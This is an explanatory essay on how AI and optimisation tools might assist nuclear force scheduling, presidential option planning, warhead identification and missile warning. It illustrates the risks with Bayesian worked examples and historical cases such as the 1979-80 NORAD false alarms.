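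A language model would be most useful for dealing with people and paperwork. It could read a message about a broken crane, turn it into a constraint for the solver, and explain to D's crew why their refit has moved. It could also write the solver's code. It makes less sense for the language model to produce the schedule itself when an exact solver can find one and prove the result, although a simple program could check the model's schedule against the rules.

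The translation into rules needs checking as well. Suppose the navy asks for "four boats available" and the language model writes this as an average over the year. The solver could then put all six boats into refit from January to March. The average would be 4.5, which satisfies the rule, but the country would have no missile submarines at sea for three months. The solver's proof would not reveal the mistake, because it applies only to the rules the solver was given.

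### What happened when the military tried

The best-documented nuclear example is the scheduling of missile crews. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC conducts 13N FAST Field Tests*, schedulers had used spreadsheets for decades, and a month's schedule could take days or even weeks. The command began developing the Force Assessment and Scheduling Tool (FAST) in May 2023 and tried it at a Wyoming missile base that August. Its analysts forecast that FAST would save each missile wing thousands of hours of work a month, and the command planned to begin using it at all three wings by the end of the year.

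FAST uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method in which the score and the limits are sums of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. Its goal is to meet the demand for crews while respecting the preferences of officers and their leaders. Mikesell's *AFGSC Code Jam* describes the tool as still in testing and handover in mid-2024. By then the program had grown to more than 3,400 lines, which made it slow to debug, a serious problem for a tool that an organisation may depend on for years. A one-day workshop cut it to just over 1,000 lines.

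Stottler Henke's tool for missile maintenance, Aurora, has a similar record. An official at the headquarters over the three missile wings said it cut the time needed to combine and check their schedules from four or five hours to minutes. That is a substantial saving, but he was describing data entry, and it doesn't show that the schedules improved. His statement also comes from Stottler Henke's press release. A later account from a project partner, Green's *CIC, government collaboration refines software for Global Strike missileers*, still calls the tool a prototype that needs testing before the Air Force decides whether to adopt it.

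Assigning aircrews to transport flights is a comparable problem. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF AI Accelerator's Fundamental Research Provides Breakthrough for Aircrew Readiness* describes a tool for this, built with about six months of flight data from a base in Charleston. The research behind it combined optimisation with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. MIT AeroAstro, the university department involved, reports that one unexpected change could previously ruin a two-week schedule that had taken days to build. The new tool can adjust schedules for such changes and plan up to six months ahead. One of its developers said there may be several very good schedules with no single best one, so the team refines the results with users.

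Predictive maintenance has a much longer and more disappointing history. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002, and in 2007 told every military unit and agency to consider it. In December 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the services had begun pilot programmes but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts (Defense News, 2022). The Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons at the time. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* covers an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system.

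The Air Force introduced a predictive tool called PANDA in 2020, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as the service's official system for this work, but having the software wasn't enough. A prediction doesn't help if the supply system won't let a unit order a part until the old one breaks, which was one of the obstacles GAO found. Many maintainers were also reluctant to change how they worked. This is understandable, because following a prediction means removing a part that still works, without ever knowing whether it would have failed. GAO's *Military Readiness* made 16 recommendations, mostly that the services plan the change properly and measure whether it helped.

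Scattered data is an even more basic problem for the Minuteman force. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that the programme keeps its important data in about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives. Working out when parts may need replacing therefore takes a lot of labour. In July 2026, after earlier attempts to centralise the data had failed, the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent that could bring together drawings, maintenance records and other data. An agent might succeed if the main difficulty was that matching thousands of inconsistent records is tedious, but it can't recover information about repairs that nobody recorded.

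Adoption may be speeding up. Admiral Correll, who has since taken over STRATCOM, and the head of US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that their teams increasingly use AI to plan routes and manage assets. They did not say how much of this involves nuclear forces, and STRATCOM also provides surveillance and intelligence for other commands.

### Mistakes that people can catch

Most errors in a peacetime schedule are caught before they do much harm. If software books three submarines into a yard with room for two, a planner can see the conflict on a calendar months ahead, and a short program could check for it automatically. If the software has no record that a crane is broken, workers at the yard will know. The usual result of an error is a late refit.

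In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives tests for whether a use of AI is relatively safe. People should have time to review the output and be able to compare it with a "ground truth", meaning facts that show whether it was right. It also helps if the stakes are low, businesses already do something similar, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and the damage from a failure can be limited. Force scheduling does well on nearly all of these tests. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and force management, and thought it might make nuclear weapons safer.

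A wrong prediction that a part is healthy is harder to notice than a scheduling error, because people can see the schedule but have no reason to inspect the part. If a model makes the same mistake about one component in all 400 missiles, technicians might leave every one of them in place, and the fault would stay hidden until a test or a war. Technicians can guard against this with little extra work by inspecting a random sample of the parts predicted to be healthy.

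### Options in a couple of minutes

Cotton said at a Washington think tank in November 2024 that he wanted to give a president options in minutes. TWZ quotes him as saying he was talking about "not decision making, but planning efforts". He added that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

Part of this planning resembles the submarine problem, and a program could instantly reject an option that relied on a submarine in refit. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests further uses. During a large nuclear war, AI might track which targets other weapons had already destroyed, or recommend sparing targets that matter little to the president's political aim. Vaddi doubts that people could keep up with all this while a president makes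 decisions minute by minute. Using AI this way might prevent some pointless destruction.

But errors are harder to catch in a crisis than in peacetime. Staff could still quickly check that a plan doesn't use the same weapon twice, but they couldn't check in two minutes whether a six-month-old intelligence report is still accurate. There is also no ground truth, at least until after the strike, for whether an opponent would see a "limited" strike as limited. For this reason, Lin considers AI better suited to optimisation than to recommending courses of action, and preparing an option for a president involves both.

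Some errors in a crisis would come from peacetime records. If those records wrongly list a missile as ready, every option that uses the missile will contain the same mistake. Reliability estimates could also introduce errors. Peter Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the official methods may overstate how well American nuclear forces would perform in wartime, which could make a president more willing to use them. He points out, for example, that the estimated chance of a weapon reaching its target assumes that the crew has already received a valid order.

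Small numbers of tests add to the uncertainty. A missile with a true reliability of 74% would still pass ten tests out of ten about one time in 20, so a perfect record in ten tests doesn't show that a missile is almost perfectly reliable. Planners have to give a solver a reliability figure, and it will produce a plan however uncertain that figure is. A president may then see "high chance of success" on a page with no mention of the doubt behind it.

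A tool can also influence the decision without making any factual error, because it selects what the president sees. Suppose it considers five options and shows the top three. It scores each one as military effect minus w times civilian harm, where w is a weight that somebody chose when designing the tool. All the values here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Option | Effect | Harm | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
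|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional strike | 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |
| Small nuclear strike | 7 | 4 | 6.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Medium nuclear strike | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | 2 | −4 |
| Large nuclear strike | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 1 | −8 |

With a weight of 0.2, all three options on the president's page are nuclear. With a weight of 1, the conventional strike is listed first and the large nuclear strike is no longer on the page. Waiting is listed only when the weight is 2. The calculations are correct each time, and the president is free to choose any option on the page, but an engineer's choice of weight may have determined whether the page included a non-nuclear option.

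Human planners also leave things out, and a president can always ask for something else, but software differs partly because it is faster. When staff spend two hours preparing options, they argue about them, and somebody may remember that the intelligence is old or ask why nobody has suggested waiting. If software produced a draft in two minutes and the staff spent the rest of the two hours looking for problems in it, the options would probably be better than they are now. Sending the draft straight to the president would save those two hours but lose the best chance to find a mistake. Cotton's remarks suggest he wanted the faster answer, and people's tendency to trust a machine's output (automation bias) would make a quick review even less reliable.

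A president's approval of one short label on a page of options could also cover many later choices. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. His scenario is set about 30 years from now, and he stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way.

Designers could reduce these problems by making the tool list the options it rejected and show whether a small change in the weights would alter the ranking. It is less clear how a frightened person with a few minutes to decide would use that information. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop wanted more psychological research on how people respond to different framings and patterns of options, with or without AI. The results would also apply to the black book, so they would be useful even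 if STRATCOM never bought such a tool.

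## Can AI tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one?

A country that detects an incoming missile needs to know what it is carrying. This can be hard to establish because some missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions, and others can take either kind of warhead. Analysts call this problem warhead ambiguity. AI can help before a launch, when analysts may have days or weeks to study bases and vehicles. It can help much less while a missile is in the air, because warning sensors don't detect what is inside a warhead. After a warhead explodes, its physical effects nearly always show whether it was nuclear, even without AI.

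*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) distinguishes false positives, in which a conventional weapon is mistaken for a nuclear one, from false negatives, in which a nuclear weapon is mistaken for a conventional one. While a missile is in flight, a false positive is the main concern because it could lead to nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike. A false negative at that stage adds little danger because the explosion will soon reveal that the weapon was nuclear. Before launch, both mistakes are dangerous. A country that mistakes nuclear missiles for conventional ones might bomb them, and their owner might then fear losing the rest of its nuclear force.

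### Bases, trucks and bunkers

Image classifiers are well suited to telling one model of missile from another. China has four versions of its DF-21 missile, two nuclear and two conventional. The nuclear DF-21A travels in a flat-topped canister on a two-piece tractor-trailer, while the conventional DF-21D has a canister with a long nose and a one-piece truck. Satellite photographs show these differences, and Acton expects human analysts to have little trouble spotting them in normal conditions, but a classifier could check far more photographs. The United States has pursued similar software for years. The Japan Times' *Pentagon's secret AI programs thwart nuclear missile strikes* (2018) describes classified research on software that searches satellite images and other data for signs of an approaching launch.

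One obstacle is a shortage of examples. In an argument summarised in War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson point out that there are few images of mobile nuclear launchers to compare with the huge number of images of ordinary trucks.

A photograph of the launcher is much less useful when the missile is dual-use. China's DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a feature known as "change the warhead, not the missile". Analysts would have to find the warhead itself, which is small and usually inside a bunker, a vehicle or the missile. Training a classifier to do this would be extremely difficult. China, Russia and the United States apparently never load nuclear warheads onto their dual-use weapons in peacetime, so there may be no photographs to label "nuclear-armed".

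Software could look for indirect signs instead, such as guards, special vehicles or trained handling troops. These signs show that a unit could receive nuclear warheads, not that it has them. In Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, Russia has renovated a site with partly buried bunkers and triple fencing. Outside experts still can't tell whether it holds any warheads or is only ready to receive them.

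American analysts made a serious mistake of this kind in Cuba in 1962. They correctly identified conventional Soviet cruise missiles at four coastal sites. Other missiles, still in crates, were a nuclear version with a nearly identical airframe, and about 80 nuclear warheads had come with them. The analysts assumed that these missiles were conventional too, and the American military planned an invasion without knowing otherwise. An image classifier could have recognised the missiles in the open, as the analysts did, but it could not have inspected the crates. Software designed on the assumption that similar missiles carry similar warheads would have made the same mistake.

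The most reliable method is to follow each launcher continuously from the moment a crew loads its warhead. AI could help by matching the same launcher across many images. But if software matches the right launcher from one image to the next 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is still following the right one after 100 images is only 37%. An enemy would also use camouflage and decoys, and move launchers when no satellite is overhead. In a war, it might attack the satellites too.

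### What the warning sensors measure

After launch, infrared satellites detect the rocket's heat, and operators use the data to judge what type of missile it is. Radars then measure its path, which shows roughly where it will land. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM rulebook for this work, parts of which may have changed since. The rulebook has a category for "event mistyping", in which operators report the wrong kind of missile event. It also defines a step called "discrimination", which separates launches that threaten American interests from those that don't, using features such as location and direction. Neither identifying the type of event nor discrimination reveals whether a warhead is nuclear or conventional.

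Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) doesn't solve the problem either. Heat and radar reflections both come from the outside of the missile, so detecting both increases confidence that a missile exists but doesn't help determine whether its warhead is nuclear.

A classifier could still help officers identify missile types, count the missiles sooner and predict their targets. If a type only ever carries nuclear warheads, identifying it shows that the attack is nuclear. The number of missiles and their targets also provide evidence. Hundreds of long-range missiles heading for American silos would suggest a nuclear attack far more strongly than one missile heading for an airfield, though officers would have little need for AI to recognize that. War on the Rocks has also published the view that AI may only incrementally improve a warning system that is already advanced.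 A small attack is harder to classify when its missiles could carry either type of warhead.

### When the evidence fits both

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes this limit exact. It describes how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

or, writing N for "nuclear", C for "conventional" and E for the evidence:

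P(N | E) / P(C | E) = [P(N) / P(C)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | C)]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this evidence if the missile is nuclear, divided by its probability if the missile is conventional. A ratio above 1 favours "nuclear", and one below 1 favours "conventional".

Suppose that a country fires one dual-use missile during a regional war. Before looking at any sensor data, analysts on the other side think there is a 5% chance that it is nuclear, which is odds of 1 to 19. All the numbers in this table are invented:

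| Evidence | Chance of it if nuclear | Chance of it if conventional | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the missile is nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 5% |
| Heat and path typical of this missile | 95% | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| The same, and warhead trucks seen leaving storage | 60% for the trucks | 6% for the trucks | 10 | 34% |
| The same, but no warhead trucks seen | 40% for no trucks | 94% for no trucks | 0.43 | 2% |

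The heat and path don't change the estimate, because they are equally likely with either warhead. Any classifier calculates its answer from this sensor data, so one that labels 90% of the nuclear missiles "nuclear" will also label 90% of the conventional ones "nuclear". More training data or a larger model won't help, and human experts looking at the same data face the same limit.

Real missiles may not be perfectly alike. For example, a heavier warhead might slightly change how the missile accelerates. If a classifier found a difference with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the estimate would rise from 5% to about 6%. That is an improvement, but it would not justify starting a nuclear war.

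When the ratio is 1, the result is the same as the estimate people started with. That estimate is a political judgement about the enemy, and software can hide it. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated nuclear and conventional launches. When the sensor data are uninformative, a well-trained classifier will give a score of 50%. An officer could easily read this as an even chance of a nuclear attack, when it means only that the sensors have added no information.

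Air Force Times' *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020) describes a simpler rule proposed by two officers of the Russian General Staff, Andrei Sterlin and Alexander Khryapin. They wrote that Russia would treat any incoming ballistic missile as nuclear because there would be no way to determine how it was armed. They are mostly right about the difficulty of telling warheads apart on missiles that come in both nuclear and conventional versions. But that doesn't justify assuming the missile is nuclear, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a low estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack low. The rule makes more sense as a threat meant to discourage the United States from building long-range conventional missiles.

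### Warheads on the move

Evidence from outside the warning system can help distinguish a nuclear missile from a conventional one. In the example, a sighting of warhead trucks raises the estimated probability that the missile is nuclear from 5% to 34%, because the trucks are ten times as likely to appear if it is. Seeing no trucks lowers the estimate only to about 2%, because warheads are easy to move unnoticed. AI could help by connecting a photograph of a storage site with a launch hours later.

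The ratio is hard to know. The figures of 60% and 6% would have to come from expert judgement, because no country has a record of past nuclear attacks to count. An enemy can also change the ratio by sending empty warhead trucks out with its conventional missiles. The trucks are then equally likely in both cases, and the ratio falls to 1.

Software that combines many reports could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one report of the trucks comes from a satellite and another from an intercepted radio message. A program that treats them as independent will multiply the odds by ten twice and arrive at 84%. If the second report adds nothing new, the right answer is still 34%. A well-designed program can allow for this, but only if its data include the source of each report, which intelligence agencies often conceal.

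Reports of warhead movements can also be wrong. During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States mistakenly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. According to Acton, this helped trigger an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

### Two missiles out of twenty-four

In 2006 the US Navy proposed to put conventional warheads on some of its Trident missiles, which until then had carried only nuclear ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018), each of 12 submarines would carry two conventional missiles, with four warheads each, alongside 22 nuclear missiles. The Pentagon wanted to be able to hit an urgent target anywhere in the world within an hour without using a nuclear weapon.

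Congress refused to fund the plan in the 2007 and 2008 budgets, though it did fund related research. Members doubted that the need was urgent, and the House and Senate armed services committees worried that Russia might mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, had told senators that the plan would not cause nuclear alarm in Moscow or Beijing and that work was under way to improve communication with other countries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Need for Transparency*.

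The Navy's plan shows how much the starting estimate matters. A Russian officer who detected one Trident and went only by the number of missiles of each type would put the chance that it was nuclear at 22 in 24, or 92%. But an American president would have far more reason to fire a conventional missile than a nuclear one. If each conventional missile was 100 times as likely to be fired as each nuclear one, the chance that it was nuclear would be about 10%, even though the sensor data was the same.

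The National Academies, which Congress asked to study the matter, took the risk seriously but thought it should not end the programme. They noted in their 2008 report that the United States and Russia had tracked hundreds of missile launches and could work out where a missile was going. This is a strong argument, because Russia has much less reason to retaliate against a missile that will land in another country. It is weaker early in the flight, when a missile bound for a country south of Russia might appear to be heading for Russia. It also fails for hypersonic gliders, which can change direction after launch.

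Other American plans, some of them older than the Navy's, tried to make conventional missiles look different. Engineers considered new rockets and flatter flight paths, and the Air Force suggested using bases that had no equipment for handling nuclear weapons and letting Russian inspectors visit them. These measures push the likelihood ratio below 1, so a classifier could help distinguish a conventional missile from a nuclear one. But they depend on Russia believing that the United States has not put a nuclear warhead on the new missile, and an inspection can't rule out that a crew loaded one afterward.

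New American weapons could again make it harder to tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one. *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one Navy office that supports Trident, a conventional hypersonic missile and a new nuclear cruise missile. Attacks might be harder to identify on radar if these weapons shared submarines or ships, not just an office. In 2020, Acton expected the nuclear cruise missile to go onto vessels that then carried only conventional weapons.

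### Thirty minutes' notice

A real test came on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired a new missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Volodymyr Zelensky first described it as having "all the characteristics" of an intercontinental missile, and the launch led to fears of nuclear escalation, according to RUSI's *The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*. The Pentagon later said it was an intermediate-range missile based on an intercontinental design. Vladimir Putin announced afterwards that the warhead was not nuclear.

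Russia had given the United States advance notice through a channel for reducing nuclear risks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the warning went out "automatically 30 minutes before the launch", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia warned US 30 minutes before launching Oreshnik medium-range ballistic missile* (2024). A reporter asked the Pentagon whether Russia had said in the notice that the launch was not a nuclear attack. In the U.S. Department of Defense's transcript, *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*, the spokeswoman repeats that the notice came through the nuclear risk reduction channels and does not answer the question.

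If Russia automatically sends the same notice before every launch of this kind, whatever the warhead, the notice gives no evidence about whether the missile is nuclear (its likelihood ratio is 1). It is still evidence against a surprise attack on the United States, because a country planning one would be unlikely to announce it. The other side would learn more from a notice that stated the warhead type, but only to the extent that it trusted the sender.

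American officials had better evidence than the notice. In the preceding days, they had warned Ukraine and other allies that Russia might launch an experimental missile, and the Pentagon said it had observed no change in Russia's nuclear posture. AI might help make such forecasts by spotting preparations at a test site, but it could not have determined from the missile's flight alone that the warhead was conventional.

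### After the explosion

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash that conventional explosives don't. The first pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. The shock wave then briefly hides the fireball, and a second, longer pulse follows as the shock wave becomes transparent. American satellites carry sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and the rulebook that Hayes analyses requires officers to assess each detonation separately, even if they have already confirmed earlier ones.

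Other evidence arrives more slowly. Seismic waves take minutes to reach distant stations. Analysts can use them to tell an explosion, which pushes rock outwards in every direction, from an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other. A huge conventional explosion would produce waves similar to those from a nuclear one, but a missile can carry only about a tonne of conventional explosive, while most nuclear weapons release the energy of thousands of tonnes. An explosion high in the air may barely shake the ground. Radioactive particles and gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but the wind may take hours or days to carry them to a detector.

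Machine learning could help to separate nuclear flashes from lightning or reflected sunlight, and small explosions from earthquakes. There are plenty of seismic recordings to train it on, but examples of atmospheric nuclear explosions are old because the last atmospheric test took place in 1980. Unusual signals can still be hard to interpret. An American satellite recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa in 1979, and experts still disagree about whether it was a secret nuclear test. There would be much less doubt about whether an attack on a city or a military base was nuclear, but the flash would not show who fired the weapon or whether anyone had ordered it.

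But this evidence comes too late for a country that plans to launch its silo missiles before enemy warheads land. Other countries may lose very little by waiting. In May 2025 India fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile at Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025). He had political reasons to stress the danger, but the flight time is plausible.

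AI would probably have added little. In 2020 Acton judged that only the United States and Russia had the equipment and procedures to order a nuclear launch before incoming warheads explode, though China might be moving toward having them. If Pakistan still lacked them, it could not have retaliated within those 45 seconds anyway. By the end of that time, it knew that the warhead was conventional. Rules requiring commanders to wait would be more useful than a faster classifier.

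### When the label is right and the danger remains

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear system with weapons that nobody mistook for nuclear ones. In May 2024 its drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025 drones launched from trucks inside Russia hit long-range bombers at several airbases. A perfect classifier would have labelled all of these weapons "conventional", but Russian leaders would also badly want to know whether a nuclear attack will follow, and the label doesn't indicate that.

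An enemy planning a nuclear attack would have good reason to destroy radars first, to make its missiles harder to detect, and to destroy bombers before they could retaliate. Bayes' rule applies here too, with "a nuclear attack is coming" in place of "this warhead is nuclear". Suppose a leader thinks the chance of an imminent nuclear attack is one in 10,000, and that a strike on a warning radar is 50 times as likely if such an attack is coming as it would be otherwise. After a strike on a radar, the estimate rises to about one in 200. Though still low, that might be enough for a government to put its nuclear forces on alert, which could frighten the other side.

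The damage matters even if no nuclear attack is planned. A country that loses a radar may have to rely on satellites alone for warnings from that direction, so the next false alarm will be harder to dismiss. A country losing bombers or missiles may feel pressure to use the rest while it can. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russian officials have long feared that the United States could threaten their nuclear forces with accurate conventional missiles, without having to use nuclear weapons first.

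Official policies reflect these fears. Russia's 2020 policy allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional strike on critical government or military sites. The United States has taken a similar position. An American policy review, quoted in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023), says "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" could justify considering nuclear weapons. Its examples include attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems.

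Russia did not respond to the Ukrainian strikes with nuclear weapons, so attacks like these don't lead automatically to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it had an obvious reason to attack the bombers, which had been firing conventional missiles at its cities. If American missiles had done the same damage, Russian leaders would have had much more reason to fear what was coming next.

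### Is a better guess safer?

Supporters of better identification can point to the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials had no direct evidence that Soviet MiG-21 fighters in Cuba had nuclear bombs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if there were warheads for the missiles, "you must assume there will be nuclear warheads" for the aircraft. President Kennedy doubted this at the time, and McNamara was wrong about the MiG-21s. AI that combined evidence from storage sites, vehicles and communications might have given Kennedy more evidence for his doubts.

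People disagree about how likely mistaken retaliation is. Acton describes optimists who think that Russia would have no rational reason to respond at once to a few incoming missiles, even if it thought they were nuclear, because most of its own forces would survive. Pessimists reply that Russia might mistake a small strike for the start of a large one. If the optimists are right, better identification would rarely change the outcome, but preventing even one mistaken retaliation would matter.

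The main objection is that a confident wrong label could be worse than no label. Suppose American commanders want to destroy some Chinese missiles but don't know whether they are nuclear. They may hold back because of that doubt. If software wrongly reports a 97% chance that the missiles are conventional, they may attack and destroy part of China's nuclear force. Acton argues that uncertainty is less likely than a mistaken belief to cause escalation, because people who know they are unsure have not misjudged the enemy. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that an operator may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong answer.

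This objection is persuasive, but it compares AI with leaders who accept that they don't know. Acton finds few examples of this. Leaders usually assume that an ambiguous weapon is nuclear, and analysts may play down their uncertainty because they expect it to be unwelcome. A cautious estimate from software could improve on that if people had time to check it. The case for AI is therefore much stronger for studying bases over several weeks than for judging whether a missile ten minutes from impact is nuclear.

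Designers could make a wrong label less likely by having the software show the starting estimate separately from the new evidence and list which reports share a source. For a dual-use missile in flight, the display should normally read "cannot tell from sensor data". A leader may not like that answer, and some officers would probably ask for a percentage, but it would mostly reflect assumptions made about the enemy before the launch.

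## How often would an AI warning system be wrong?

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening (a false alarm). Nobody knows how often an AI system would do either, but nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. The best protection is a second system that doesn't fail for the same reasons. AI could strengthen or ruin that protection, depending on how engineers connect it.

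### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. A sensor and its software detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. All these rates are invented. Over a million days there would be about ten attacks, and the sensor would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be right only about 1% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

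P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

The 99% figure is the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, which is easily confused with the chance that an alarm is real. Raising the figure to 100% would barely change the chance that an alarm is real, because false alarms would still outnumber attacks by 100 to one.

The same alarm is more likely to be right in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the daily chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be right about half the time. However, a crisis could also bring more false alarms, because there is more activity to misinterpret. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the warning satellites. In recent wars, hundreds of missiles may be fired in a day.

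Cold War figures suggest that one false alarm in 1,000 days is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the emergency calls in which American command posts compared their data. Between January 1979 and June 1980, 147 of these calls concerned detections that might have threatened North America. Four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is about one conference every 137 days, and none concerned an attack. No alarm reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

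### Two sensors, one model

A second sensor helps enormously if its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. Both would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. If officers treat an attack as confirmed only when both sensors report it, the results over a million days are:

| Arrangement | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
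| One sensor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, with a tenth of one's false alarms also appearing on the other | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |

Waiting for both sensors to raise an alarm lowers the detection rate only slightly, from 99% to 98%. But the benefit nearly disappears if the sensors share even a small fraction of their mistakes. If 1% of one sensor's false alarms also appear on the other, only half of double alarms indicate a real attack.

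Dual phenomenology pairs infrared satellites with radars so that each provides an independent check on the other. Engineers could lose that independence by feeding both sets of data into one AI model. The combined model might well be more accurate on an ordinary day, because it can use faint evidence from each sensor. However, a fault in the model could make a nonexistent missile appear in both sets of results, and the officer's screen would still show that two sensors had confirmed the attack.

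Two models may also learn the same mistake if engineers train both on the same simulated attacks, so their errors aren't necessarily independent. A safer design would use separately developed models, combine their answers with a simple rule, and give officers direct access to the data from each sensor.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Direct access to sensor data showed that the worst American false alarms on record were false. The series that included them began on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, in Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a military aide at the White House, heard that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast. He said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

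On 9 November 1979, data simulating a huge Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to other command posts. Staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, released with others as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

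Brown wrote that officers reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts of the nuclear forces' response also conflict. Wright (2015) says in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces increased their alert. Brown had better access to the facts than Wright, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

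Brown also told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March. The next day, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, partly because a general was monitoring each test.

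The next alarm came on 14 March, Washington time, when Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. A missile's early path fits a range of possible landing points, and Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range for one of these missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but it was not an attack.

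The alarms of June 1980 began in the communications equipment. NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. SAC's screens showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers realised within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

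NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced the same false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that crews started their engines again. Brown later reported that engineers could not make the 46-cent chip fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

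NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, so it added a display to show them. It also changed the format of the line checks and added software to compare outgoing messages with the original data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) describes a separate $16 million test centre that kept simulated attacks away from the live computers. These changes dealt with known faults, but GAO warned that no system could cover every exception. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

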